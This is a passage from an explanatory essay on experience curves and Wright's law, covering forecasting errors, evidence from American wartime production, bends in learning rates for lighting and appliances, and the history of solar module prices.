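A time trend fitted before any of these changes would miss all of them, and refitting it to newer data can still leave large errors. Suppose a forecaster waits five years after the change and then extends the average decline of those five years. For the product with the fivefold jump, that average is about 11% a year, which gives a forecast of 10 for year 20. The actual cost is 25, because the improvement is slowing. For the product with permanently faster growth, the average is only 6.9% a year, which gives a forecast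 of 24 for year 20. The actual cost is 13, because the improvement is still speeding up.

An experience curve gives the right answer in every case, but only if the production forecast is also right. A forecaster who expected production to keep growing at 15% a year, when it actually grew at 45%, would make the same error as the time trend. However, the error in cost is proportionally smaller than the error in production. After ten years, annual production is about ten times the forecast, but cumulative production is only four times the forecast because it includes earlier years, when the gap was smaller. The cost forecast is still 56% too high.

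Past projections of solar costs show how much this can matter. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 that nine teams had made using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate. The average projected fall in the investment cost of solar systems was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost of solar power actually fell by 15% a year. Models of this kind commonly use Wright's law, but they also limit how quickly a technology can spread and often set a minimum cost for it.

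With a 20% learning rate, a cost decline of 2.6% a year corresponds to experience growing by only 8.5% a year. Solar energy production had grown by an average of 44% a year over about three decades, according to Way and colleagues. At that rate, the same formula gives a decline of about 11% a year, which is much closer to the actual decline but still too small. Projecting too little deployment was probably a large part of the error, but the cost floors could also have limited the projected decline, and something beyond a 20% learning rate must have contributed to the actual fall.

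Way and colleagues also tested their own version of Wright's law on past data for solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell within its 95% ranges. These tests, too, used actual deployment, so they do not show that anyone could have forecast it.

Wright's law requires a forecast of production, and that extra work is one reason to prefer a time trend when nothing unusual seems likely to happen. Baumgärtner and Farmer used a time trend for their main solar and wind forecasts partly for simplicity. Lafond and colleagues make a similar recommendation for business as usual, but they consider Wright's law more useful where production is itself a decision. For example, a government considering a large solar programme already knows roughly how much it would buy and wants to know how much cheaper the panels would become as a result. A time trend can't estimate that effect, because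 its forecast is the same however many panels the government buys.

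## Whether production causes costs to fall

A government that buys solar panels to make them cheaper assumes that production causes costs to fall. The forecasting tests cannot confirm this, because a product whose cost depended only on time would still have an experience curve as long as its production grew steadily. The best evidence comes from American factories in the Second World War, where production rose and fell for military reasons. It suggests that production experience accounted for about half of the fall in costs, although the share is quite uncertain.

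### Three objections

Lower costs can cause higher production, because cheaper goods sell more. Economists call this reverse causality. If a new technique halves the price of a product, people may buy several times as many, and cumulative production will soon rise. A plot of cost against cumulative production then looks like an experience curve, even though the extra production didn't cause the fall in cost. The same problem arises in AI, where better models attract more spending on computing power.

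Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to cumulative production. In their study of American war production, Lafond and colleagues cite knowledge from other industries and better economic institutions. Research is another possible cause. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that a model with cumulative production as its only explanatory variable attributes all the savings from research to production, and so overestimates learning by doing. Modelling research separately could help if research budgets and production grew at different rates, but the data are often missing.

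A researcher could try to allow for other causes by adding a time trend to the regression. But when production grows steadily, a regression can hardly separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. This problem, called multicollinearity, also made Nordhaus's law forecast so badly. It makes the estimates very imprecise, though it does not push them in any particular direction. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of defects at a car plant in which time and experience had effects of opposite sign in weekly data, but not in the larger set of daily data. In a study of renewable energy, adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience.

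Learning is still real. Psychologists have timed people practising tasks such as rolling cigars or reading upside-down text, and found that they got faster in a regular way. Reverse causality is not a concern in such experiments, but they are little help in working out how much of the fall in the price of a solar module comes from making more modules.

### How a regression can find learning where there is none

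Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, used a simple model to show how the objections combine. In the model, cost depends on both experience and time:

C = C₀·Z^(−b)·e^(−at)

Here b is the true experience exponent and a is the rate of the exogenous trend. A second equation describes the buyers, who pay a price equal to cost:

Q = D₀·C^(−ε)·e^(dt)

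Q is annual production, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. The rate d is how fast sales would grow if the price stayed the same.

Suppose that cost and production both change exponentially, so annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate g. The two equations then become

m = a + b·g

g = d + ε·m

where m is the rate of cost decline. Cost falls partly because experience grows, and production grows partly because cost falls. Solving the two together gives

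m = (a + b·d)/(1 − b·ε)

g = (d + ε·a)/(1 − b·ε)

(This requires b·ε to be less than 1. Otherwise each price cut would raise sales enough to cause an even bigger price cut, and growth would explode.) A researcher who fits an ordinary experience curve to this product will find the exponent

m/g = (a + b·d)/(d + ε·a)

This equals the true exponent b only if there is no exogenous trend. If there is one, the fitted exponent is too high.

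For example, suppose production has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Suppose also that cost falls at 0.05 a year for other reasons, demand would grow at 0.10 a year at a constant price, and the elasticity of demand is 1. Production then grows at 0.15 a year. The fitted exponent is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%. This is almost exactly the figure usually associated with Wright, even though production does not reduce cost in this example.

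If demand would not grow without price cuts, d is zero and the fitted exponent is 1/ε, whatever the value of b. The exponent then measures only how buyers respond to prices and gives no information about how production affects costs.

The error matters most when somebody tries to change production. The three products in the table below have the same history, with cost falling at 0.05 a year and production growing at 0.15, and the same elasticity of 1. The last column gives the long-run rate of cost decline if a government raises the underlying growth of demand from 0.10 to 0.20 a year.

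| Product | Exogenous trend (a) | True exponent (b) | Cost decline before | Cost decline after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Some learning | 0.028 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Learning only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

An experience curve fitted to the past predicts the bottom row in every case.

In this model, if a is zero, the fitted exponent is correct however strongly buyers respond to price, so reverse causality alone does not bias it. But the model leaves out random shocks, which can bias the exponent. Thompson's 2012 article includes a simulation in which cost depends only on time and on persistent shocks, while demand responds to price. The usual regressions still find an effect of experience on cost. This makes sense because a lasting drop in cost raises sales in the following years, so experience grows faster while cost is unusually low.

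Thompson's result also limits what we can learn from irregular growth. Years in which production speeds up or slows down can help separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, but only if something other than cost caused the change in production.

### American war production

Lafond and colleagues studied the Second World War because military needs, rather than prices, determined how much equipment the United States ordered. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, the government had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three, in order of priority: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. In 1943, an official board reviewing military purchases wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

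Price still had some influence. The government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar airplanes, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. However, many factories were already near full capacity, which limited how much extra work the government could give the most efficient firms. Cheap airplanes also could not replace ships or ammunition, so substitution should matter less for broad categories than for individual products.

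The war also made the effects of experience and time easier to separate. Military production grew very quickly, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945. Once production levelled off, costs would keep falling at the old rate if only time mattered, but would fall more slowly if only experience mattered.

Labour per M-20 armoured car kept falling after Ford cut output, which counts against the idea that low costs depend on a high rate of output. This does not rule out an exogenous trend, which would also have kept reducing the hours. The straight line on the log-log plot suggests that the decline slowed as experience accumulated more slowly, but reliably distinguishing the effect of experience from an exogenous trend takes data on many products.

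Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets:

- **Labour hours.** There are 152 monthly series of the hours needed per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, usually a particular model at a particular plant. Five are for types of ship, and 23 come from Ford's archives and mostly concern motor vehicles.
- **Unit costs.** For 523 products of all kinds, they combined monthly production figures with an early and a late unit cost. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. Many of the pairs are three years apart.
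- **Contract prices.** Ten monthly price indices cover the War Department and its branches from January 1942 to August 1945. They are based on contracts for about half of the department's purchases by value.

Lafond and colleagues then related monthly changes in cost to monthly changes in experience, and included a constant for the exogenous trend:

change in ln C = −a − b·(change in ln Z) + noise

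For unit costs, they used the change between the two available dates. The table gives the main results from their 2020 working paper, with all rates per month.

| Dataset | Fall in cost | Growth of experience | Exogenous trend (a) | Exponent (b) | Exogenous share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 2.2% | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.4% | 0.055 | 60% |
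| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.106 | 54% |

In the labour data, experience contributed 0.217 × 20.1%, or about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall, and the exogenous trend contributed the other 2.2. In the two datasets that measure costs or prices, experience contributed a little less than half of the fall.

The exponents are lower than an ordinary experience curve would give. Without the time trend, the same method gives exponents of 0.253 for labour hours, 0.098 for unit costs and 0.189 for contract prices. Leaving out the trend would therefore exaggerate the effect of experience by about 17% for labour hours and nearly 80% for the other two.

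Annual or monthly output had almost no effect once Lafond and colleagues accounted for experience and time, so they found no convincing evidence of economies of scale. In the version published in 2022, they still conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

### How much to trust the split

The split is sensitive to the method. For the published version, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) repeated the analysis in many ways in *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*. Their main estimate of the exogenous trend's share for labour hours is still 33%. But when they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the trend rose from 2.2% to 3.6% a month, which would put its share at about 55%. When they fitted the level of labour hours rather than monthly changes, the trend was only 0.4% a month and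 its share about 6%. In versions that allowed for persistent errors in the levels, the trend changed sign.

The contract prices are weaker evidence. In the main regression, neither the exogenous trend nor the effect of experience differs significantly from zero. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, but the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. The labour results barely changed in the same test.

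Another uncertainty is how much experience factories had before the war. This matters because the same wartime output is a smaller proportional increase for an industry that starts with more experience. Lafond and colleagues could not find prior production figures for every product, so they estimated them by category. For example, American factories made about 60,000 airplanes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that prior experience with each model was equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 built during the war, they assumed prior experience equivalent to building 136 planes.

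The exogenous trend could explain the whole decline in contract prices only if prior experience were about one-twentieth of what they estimated. They consider a systematic error of more than a factor of five very unlikely. In the working paper, they put the highest plausible exogenous share at about 70%.

Factories may also lose experience over time, in which case recent production should count for more than old production. A loss of 9% a month fits the labour data best, and it leaves about a third of the experience after a year. Under that assumption, the exogenous share rises from 33% to 46%.

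The trend in the labour data is equivalent to a fall of about 23% a year, far more than we would expect from general technological progress. Some of it was probably due to the war itself, as the government and firms invested in new machinery and research. These improvements were "exogenous" only in the sense that they did not follow a particular product's experience.

Research could have affected both estimates. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products, but federal research spending grew very quickly during the war. Research that lowered costs while experience was growing would make both experience and time look more important than they were. But much military research was meant to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper, and could have raised unit costs.

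The results may not apply directly to modern energy technologies or electronics. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas solar modules and memory chips go through many generations of design. A fixed design makes costs easier to measure, but it also excludes savings from redesign.

Experience curves also differed a lot between products. Most of the War Department's branches had fairly similar curves, but prices rose for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing. Such goods had already been produced for a long time, so the war added relatively little to their cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues recommend checking whether a product's cost has fallen with experience in the past before spending money to increase its production.

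*The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, citing work by Field, argues that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories suddenly changed what they made. The costs of individual weapons could fall over the same period if factories were inefficient when they switched to unfamiliar products and then improved. In that case, some of the measured learning was recovery from the disruption, which an established industry could not repeat by growing faster.

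### Machinery, research and pressure to expand

More detailed studies suggest that cumulative production often gets credit for improvements that had other causes. The best-known example is Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Rapping (1965) attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and organisations. Thompson (2001) collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that Rapping had greatly overstated the effect of learning. Most of the improvement in labour productivity came from additional capital.

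This weakens the case for learning by doing more than the case for stimulating demand. A large order can lead a yard to buy cranes and welding equipment, so demand still reduces the labour needed per ship. But the equipment costs money, so total cost falls by a smaller proportion than labour does.

Mishina's B-17 study is harder to reconcile with Wright's law. He accounted for capital and rejected cumulative production as the source of the improvement, partly because productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled down production. Cumulative production was still rising then, so Wright's law implies that labor hours per plane should have kept falling, though more slowly. A steady exogenous trend also implies that they should have kept falling. Perhaps the plant improved because it had to expand, and stopped improving when it no longer had to.

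Similarly, Ilzetzki found in *Learning by necessity* (2024) that plants responded to surging demand by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly when they were short of capacity. If pressure matters most, a large order may lower costs quickly, but the same number of units spread over many years may lower them much less. But Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative production does not hold across their larger dataset, and the M-20 is one clear counterexample.

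Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large producer of speciality chemicals and found that costs followed experience most closely for products whose manufacturing process the company had specifically researched. They argued that cumulative production affects the return on such research. A process improvement that saves $1 a kilogram is worth $1 million a year for a product that sells a million kilograms, but only $10,000 for one that sells 10,000. A company therefore has more reason to look for savings on a product with large and growing sales.

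Here production influences cost, but expected production may matter more than the number of units made so far. A credible promise to buy a product for ten years could lead a company to start research before it has made many units. A single large order with no prospect of more might give the company just as much experience but lead to much less research.

Funk and Magee found progress before commercial production, when there was little or no production experience to explain it. This is a more basic challenge to Wright's law, which can account for these gains only if we stretch the definition of experience to include prototypes and laboratory work. But early progress does not show that production has no effect later, since the main drivers may change once a factory exists.

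The 2016 study by Magee and others also favours a time trend, because it found that costs fell exponentially without exponential growth in patents. If costs depended on cumulative patents in the way Wright's law describes, they could fall exponentially only if cumulative patents grew exponentially. However, patents measure inventive activity and may be a poor substitute for units produced, so the study is stronger evidence against a fixed return to patenting than against a fixed return to production.

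These findings make it unlikely that practice on the factory floor explains most experience curves. They are more compatible with the broader claim that higher demand lowers costs, because demand may increase both investment and research. Lafond and colleagues make only this broader claim, and treat experience as a proxy for whatever grows along with it.

### What an exogenous trend does to a bend

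With an exogenous trend, the earlier equation for the rate of cost decline becomes

m = a + b·r

where r is again the growth rate of experience. Only the second term responds to a change in production growth.

Suppose cost is falling at 10% a year and half of the decline is exogenous. If experience starts growing twice as fast, the part due to experience rises from 5% to 10% while the exogenous part stays at 5%. The total becomes 15%, whereas Wright's law alone would predict 20%. If production stops growing, the decline eventually slows to 5% instead of approaching zero. The table gives the results for other shares. All percentages are logarithmic rates.

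| Exogenous share of a 10% decline | Experience growth doubles | Experience growth halves | Experience growth falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| One-third | 16.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| One-half | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After ten years of doubled growth, cost would be at about 22% of its starting level if half of the original decline was exogenous, and at 14% if none was. A big government order would also lower cost by less: the fivefold jump in production in the earlier example eventually put cost 40% below its old path, but the figure is about 23% if the true exponent is only half as large. The government would then have to compare this gain with the savings from waiting, since the exogenous part of the decline happens whether or not it places the order.

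An exogenous trend can also make returns to experience appear to change when they have not. Suppose experience was growing at 0.15 a year while cost fell at 0.10, and half of that decline was exogenous. The true exponent is 0.33, a learning rate of 21%, but dividing 0.10 by 0.15 gives an apparent exponent of 0.67 and a learning rate of 37%. If experience growth doubles to 0.30, cost falls at 0.15 and the apparent learning rate drops to 29%. If experience growth instead halves to 0.075, the apparent rate rises to 50%. An ordinary experience curve would suggest that each doubling of experience cut costs by less in the boom and by more in the slowdown, although the true learning rate was 21% throughout.

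## Telling a change in input growth from a change in returns

Changes in material prices and profit margins can make the learning rate appear to change when it hasn't, as can an exogenous trend. To find out why a price trend bent, we need to list everything that could have moved the price and check each against the record.

### The parts of a price decline

Most records contain prices rather than costs, so m will now stand for the yearly rate at which the price falls. It is the sum of four terms:

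m = b·r + a + i + k

As before, b·r is the experience exponent times the growth rate of experience, and a is the exogenous trend. The term i is the contribution of input prices, which for each input is its share of total cost times the rate at which its price falls. If steel makes up 30% of a product's cost and gets 10% cheaper in a year, i is about 0.03. The term k is the rate at which the product's price falls relative to its cost as margins shrink. i is negative when input prices rise, and k is negative when margins widen.

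A margin that falls from 30% to 10% of the price over five years adds 0.05 a year to m while it is falling and nothing once it stops.

A bend is a change in m, and it splits up in the same way:

change in m = b̄·(change in r) + r̄·(change in b) + changes in a, i and k

Here b̄ is the average of the exponents before and after the bend, and r̄ is the average of the two growth rates. With these averages the formula is exact, so it also works when input growth and returns change together. Suppose r rises from 0.16 to 0.24 while b rises from 0.32 to 0.50, and the other terms are zero. Then m rises from 0.051 to 0.12. Faster input growth accounts for 0.033 of the increase and higher returns for 0.036.

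### One time trend, two experience curves

Suppose the prices of two hypothetical technologies both fall at 0.051 a year for five years and then at 0.12 a year. In the first, experience growth rises from 0.16 to 0.375 a year while the exponent stays at 0.32, a learning rate of 20%. In the second, experience keeps growing at 0.16 a year, but the exponent rises from 0.32 to 0.75, a learning rate of about 40%.

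| Year | Price of either technology | Experience, if growth rose | Experience, if returns rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 77 | 223 | 223 |
| 10 | 42 | 1,451 | 495 |

Prices alone don't distinguish the two technologies. We first date the bend on the plot of log price against time, which gives year 5. Next we measure the growth of experience before and after that date. Then we replot the prices against experience, with both axes logarithmic, and check whether the bend remains. For the technology whose experience growth rose, the bend disappears, and the slope is 0.32 both before and after year 5. For the technology whose returns rose, the bend remains, and the slope changes from 0.32 to 0.75.

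To keep the price falling at a rate of 0.12 for another ten years, the industry with faster growth would have to multiply its cumulative production by about 43, while the industry with higher returns would have to multiply its own by only five.

Real bends are rarely this sharp. Experience growth usually takes years to catch up with a change in output growth, so the bend has no exact date.

If the bend disappears on the experience plot, faster input growth is enough to explain it, but falling prices could still have caused the growth in production. If sales grow only because the price falls, as in Nordhaus's model, the experience plot can have the same slope before and after the bend even though production has no effect on cost. An analyst therefore also has to find out why production sped up. Growth that followed a new subsidy or a military order is better evidence that production lowers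 cost than growth that followed a price cut.

If the bend remains, higher returns could explain it, but so could a change in a, i or k. Comparing the experience plot with the time plot again helps, because an exogenous trend can steepen the experience curve when production growth slows. If the time plot is still straight, the price trend did not bend.

Noise in prices limits how well an analyst can make this distinction. Suppose prices in the two invented industries also had independent yearly shocks of 0.145, the typical size for solar modules. With five years of data on each side of the bend, the estimated change in m would typically be off by 0.09, more than the true change of 0.069. An analyst would need about 35 years on each side before the change was twice its typical error. With shocks of 0.05, four or five years on each side would be enough.

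### Finding the break

Analysts can also let the data choose the date. Smith, Wei and Sohn (2015), in *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs*, used segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a break point c:

ln C = β₀ + β₁·x + β₂·max(0, x − c)

The last term is zero before the break, so the slope changes from β₁ to β₁ + β₂ at the break. The method dates a bend in the time trend if x is the year, but Smith and colleagues wanted to find a bend in the experience curve, which requires x to be the logarithm of cumulative production. They tried a range of break points, discarded those where β₂ was not statistically significant, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

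Adding breaks to a trend always improves the fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can be used to choose how many to allow, because it penalises each additional parameter; a lower score is better. However, trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a false break more likely, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for this search. Cost shocks also often accumulate, and a series that wanders at random can look like two straight lines with different slopes.

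### Experience curves that steepened

Smith and colleagues applied the method to compact fluorescent lamps, the energy-saving bulbs that preceded LEDs, from 1990 to 2007. With global production as the measure of experience, the learning rate was 20.9% until 1998 and 51.4% afterwards. Adding one break improved the AIC from −46.9 to −89.4, and adding a second worsened it slightly to −89.0. With North American sales as the measure, the learning rate rose from 22.3% to 79.2% in 1998, then dropped to −1.0% after 2005.

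Around 1998, the US Department of Energy began pooling orders from apartment owners for bulbs small enough to fit ordinary fixtures, and three manufacturers brought out 16 new models. The government extended its Energy Star efficiency label to the bulbs in 1999. In 2001 the European Union imposed steep tariffs on Asian manufacturers, which then turned to North America and competed there on price. Better designs might count as higher returns, but thinner profit margins do not. Smith and colleagues suggest that margins may explain more of the price decline in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but do not separate the two effects.

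In *A retrospective investigation of energy efficiency standards*, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2014) found similar bends in the prices of household appliances. They fitted two experience curves to each price series and estimated both exponents and the year of the break from the data. The table shows their exponents converted to learning rates.

| Appliance | First efficiency standard | Break in the price curve | Learning rate before | Learning rate after |
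|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, US | 1977 | 1995 | 44% | 65% |
| Clothes washers, US | 1988 | 1987 | 27% | 49% |
| Room air conditioners, US | 1979 | 1973 | 17% | 41% |
| Central air conditioners, US | 1979 | 1974 | 5% | 18% |
| Refrigerators, Netherlands | 1999 | 2001 | 16% | 43% |

Van Buskirk and colleagues suggest that efficiency standards may have led manufacturers to innovate. The timing fits well for washers but badly for American refrigerators, whose price trend bent about 18 years after the first standard. The Dutch estimate is uncertain by more than a decade. The researchers point out that manufacturers might have acted before a standard took effect, but the 95% range for the bend in room air conditioner prices ends in early 1974, before Congress passed the 1975 act that led to the first national standards.

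Life-cycle cost, which is an appliance's price plus the cost of the energy it uses, bent closer to the dates of the standards. But the standards directly required appliances to use less energy, so this timing is weaker evidence about returns than it looks.

The appliance learning rates also seem too high to reflect experience alone. The price of American refrigerators fell by 65% with each doubling of cumulative shipments. Refrigerators were already a mature product by 1995, so shipments may have been adding less and less to the cumulative total while prices kept falling for other reasons. A fit against cumulative shipments cannot distinguish this from higher returns.

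Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, found downward bends in five of six energy technologies and linked all five, to some degree, to government deployment programmes. An earlier report of the same title covers eight technologies and lists the five that bent: electronic ballasts, magnetic ballasts, compact fluorescent lamps, general fluorescent lighting and installed solar systems. (A ballast regulates the current in a fluorescent lamp.) For electronic ballasts, the learning rate was 8% from 1986 to 1991 and 23% from 1992 to 2005.

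Five out of six overstates the evidence, because four of the five are closely connected lighting products. According to Smith and colleagues, electronic ballasts made up 90% of the manufacturing cost of compact fluorescent lamps in the late 1980s. The researchers also chose technologies with a known history of deployment programmes, so there is no comparison group to show how often experience curves bend without such a programme. Their results are good evidence that a constant learning rate can be a poor description of a product's history, but much weaker evidence that the programmes changed that rate.

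### Components that learn at different speeds

Experience curves can also flatten. Johnstone's *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (2022) cites tests in which forecasters used early production lots to predict the labour needed for later ones. Even under ideal conditions, their predictions were off by about 25% in either direction, which Johnstone attributes mainly to the curves often not being straight. *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* (2020) supports a formula in which the learning rate falls as more units are made.

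Asher's old argument about components offers one explanation. If a product's cost is a sum of parts, its overall exponent at any moment is the average of the parts' exponents, weighted by their current shares of the cost:

b_total = s₁·b₁ + s₂·b₂ + …

Suppose a product costs $100 to make. A material that never gets cheaper accounts for $20, so the total cost can't fall below that. The other $80 is manufacturing, which has a 20% learning rate. The overall learning rate starts at 16%. After five doublings of cumulative production, the product costs $46 and the overall rate is 11%. After ten, it costs $29 and the overall rate is 6%, although manufacturing still gets 20% cheaper with every doubling.

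Components with constant learning rates can flatten an experience curve but never steepen it, because the costs of the components that improve fastest shrink and the slower ones make up a growing share of the total. The downward bends in lighting therefore need another explanation, such as a new design, a component that began to improve faster, or a change in margins.

Coal-fired electricity in the United States has a cost floor, and parts of it improved at very different speeds. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* divides its cost into fuel, capital, and operation and maintenance, and traces the changes in each to their sources. From 1902 to 1970 the total fell by 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 90%. Higher thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity, accounted for 55% of the fall, running plants closer to full capacity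 for 26%, and cheaper construction for 12%. Changes in coal prices slightly offset the decline.

Efficiency and capacity use cannot exceed 100%, so about four-fifths of the decline came from sources that were bound to run out. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. The average reached 32 to 34% around 1960 and stayed there, partly because further gains required hotter steam, higher pressures and expensive materials. After that, the price of coal largely determined the cost of fuel. Coal prices fluctuate without a long-term trend, so they set a moving floor under the cost of electricity. Fuel costs rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974, when an oil embargo and the threat of a miners' strike pushed coal prices up.

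From 1970 to 2006 the total cost rose by 1.8 cents, and higher construction costs accounted for 88% of the increase. Some of this was a change in the product, since new laws required plants to pollute less. But by one estimate, sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to construction costs and cooling towers added 6%, while construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987. Slower building, smaller plants and higher interest rates also made electricity more expensive, and researchers only partly understand the rest of the increase. A single experience curve fitted to the whole period would combine all these effects into one learning rate.

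A young technology's components make its costs harder to forecast because nobody knows what each one's learning rate will be. For water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) divides a project's capital cost into the stack (where the water is split), the supporting equipment, and engineering and construction. Factories mass-produce the stack, so it may have a high learning rate. But the other two make up most of the cost, and similar parts of solar projects have often become cheaper more slowly than the modules. A forecaster who applies the stack's learning rate to the whole project will probably overestimate how fast costs will fall.

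### Whose experience counts

It is also unclear which production should count as experience. The two main kinds of electrolyser, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), use different materials and manufacturing processes. If they share one experience curve, PEM stacks get cheaper even when companies build only alkaline ones. Atouife and Jenkins consider this a strong assumption, but treating the two as completely separate may also be wrong because some knowledge could carry over.

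The same question arises when comparing countries. If the world's installed capacity doubles five times while one country's doubles once, a 20% learning rate implies that the country's construction costs fall by 67% if learning is global and by 20% if it is local. Atouife and Jenkins find it plausible that construction learning is mostly local, since it depends on permits and local labour, while learning for supporting equipment could be local or global.

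Choosing the wrong geographic boundary for experience can distort the learning rate. Suppose a product's price falls at 0.12 a year everywhere, while experience grows at 0.30 a year worldwide and 0.15 in one region. The learning rate is 24% when measured against world experience and 43% against regional experience. This probably partly explains the 79% learning rate for compact fluorescent lamps in North America. The bulbs came from a global industry, and the region's share of annual sales dropped from about 25% in the early and mid-1990s to roughly 10% in the 2000s. If a region's share changes partway through a record, its experience curve can bend even when the global one is straight.

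Van Buskirk and colleagues used American shipments for the American appliances and European shipments for the Dutch refrigerators. They note that this works as long as manufacturers' global shipments grow consistently with local shipments.

### Missing years and unusual years

The correction that Lafond and colleagues use for production before the first recorded year comes down to a short formula:

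Z₀ = Q₀/g

where Q₀ is production in the first recorded year and g is its yearly percentage growth written as a fraction. The formula follows from adding up the earlier years. If output always grew by a fraction g, then the previous year's output was Q₀/(1 + g), the year before that it was Q₀/(1 + g)², and so on, and the total is Q₀/g. An industry that made 100 units in its first recorded year and grew 25% a year would have made 400 before then.

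Leaving out units made before records began can create a bend. If an industry's true experience grows by 25% a year, from 500 units at the end of the first recorded year to 625 a year later, a researcher who starts counting from zero sees it grow from 100 to 225. If the true learning rate is 20%, the apparent rate between those two years is only 6%. By the tenth recorded year the missing units matter much less, and the apparent rate is 18%. The curve seems to steepen even though the true learning rate has stayed at 20%.

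The correction assumes that early output grew at the same rate as recorded output, but many products grow fastest when they are new. For those products, the estimated total is too high, and the corrected record includes too much initial experience. Repeating the analysis with half and double the estimated amount is a good way to check whether the bend still appears.

The choice of first and last year can matter just as much. Suppose experience grows at 0.16 a year for ten years and the true learning rate is 20%. If the record begins during a shortage, with the price 30% above its normal level, and ends in a glut, with the price 15% below, a line between the two endpoints gives a learning rate of 33%. If the record begins in the glut and ends in the shortage, the line gives 4%.

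Learning rates estimated from short records are especially sensitive to individual data points. Smith and colleagues re-examined an earlier experience curve for compact fluorescent lamps that used prices from only 1992, 1993, 1994 and 1998. Its learning rate was about 21%, but rose to about 37% when they left out 1998.

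## Solar modules

Solar modules are the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. In 2021 dollars, their price fell from about $87 per watt of capacity in 1976 to less than $0.08 at the end of 2025. Over the whole period, the price fell by about 26% with each doubling of cumulative production, but in some years it did not fall at all, and in one year it halved. Faster production growth can explain much of why the price fell faster after 2004, but very little of its collapse after 2021, when manufacturers had far more factories than they needed.

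### Fifty years of prices

The yearly figures up to 2021 come from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), which lists average module prices and the total capacity installed worldwide. Installed capacity is a good substitute for cumulative production, since most modules go into use soon after they leave the factory. Gapminder copied the series from Our World in Data, whose *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains that the series joins three sources, changing source in 2004 and 2010, and that the prices since 2010 are for modules sold in Europe. A change of source can create a false jump, so small differences between neighbouring years don't mean much.

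Between 1976 and 1988 the price fell from $87 to $9.85 per watt. Installed capacity grew 130-fold, but only from about 1 megawatt to 141, less than many single solar farms have today. Growth then slowed, and so did the price decline. The price took another 16 years to reach $4.11.

In the 2000s Germany and other countries began to subsidise solar power on a large scale. Many used feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity. Annual installations worldwide rose from about 190 megawatts in 2000 to about 6,200 in 2008.

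The supply of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, could not keep up with demand. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, explain that solar companies had mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected. Around 2006 the solar industry's demand for polysilicon overtook the chip industry's, and polysilicon prices surged. Module prices rose from $4.11 in 2004 to $4.56 in 2007, even though installed capacity almost tripled.

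The dates of the shortage are somewhat uncertain. Kavlak and colleagues place it in 2005–2008. The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* (2026), a yearly industry survey by the German engineering association VDMA, places it in 2004–2006. Module prices did not drop sharply until 2009, which fits the later dates better.

Once polysilicon producers had expanded, the price of modules fell by 82%, from $4.15 in 2008 to $0.73 in 2013, and by 2021 it was $0.27. Chinese companies were expanding quickly between 2008 and 2013. VDMA treats 2006 as the start of mass production in China, and PV Tech's *IRENA* cites an estimate that the country now has around 85% of the world's module manufacturing capacity.

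Manufacturers then built too many factories. At the end of 2025 they could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but they shipped only 706. Prices halved in 2023, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). They fell again in 2024, to about $0.08, and recovered to about $0.09 by the end of 2025 (both in 2025 dollars). PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the recovery mainly to Chinese reforms that led to a freeze on new factories. Many manufacturers lost money at these prices. PV Tech's *IEA PVPS report* mentions that Meyer Burger, a long-established Swiss company, announced its exit and blamed "unsustainable" import prices.

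### How much of each bend production explains

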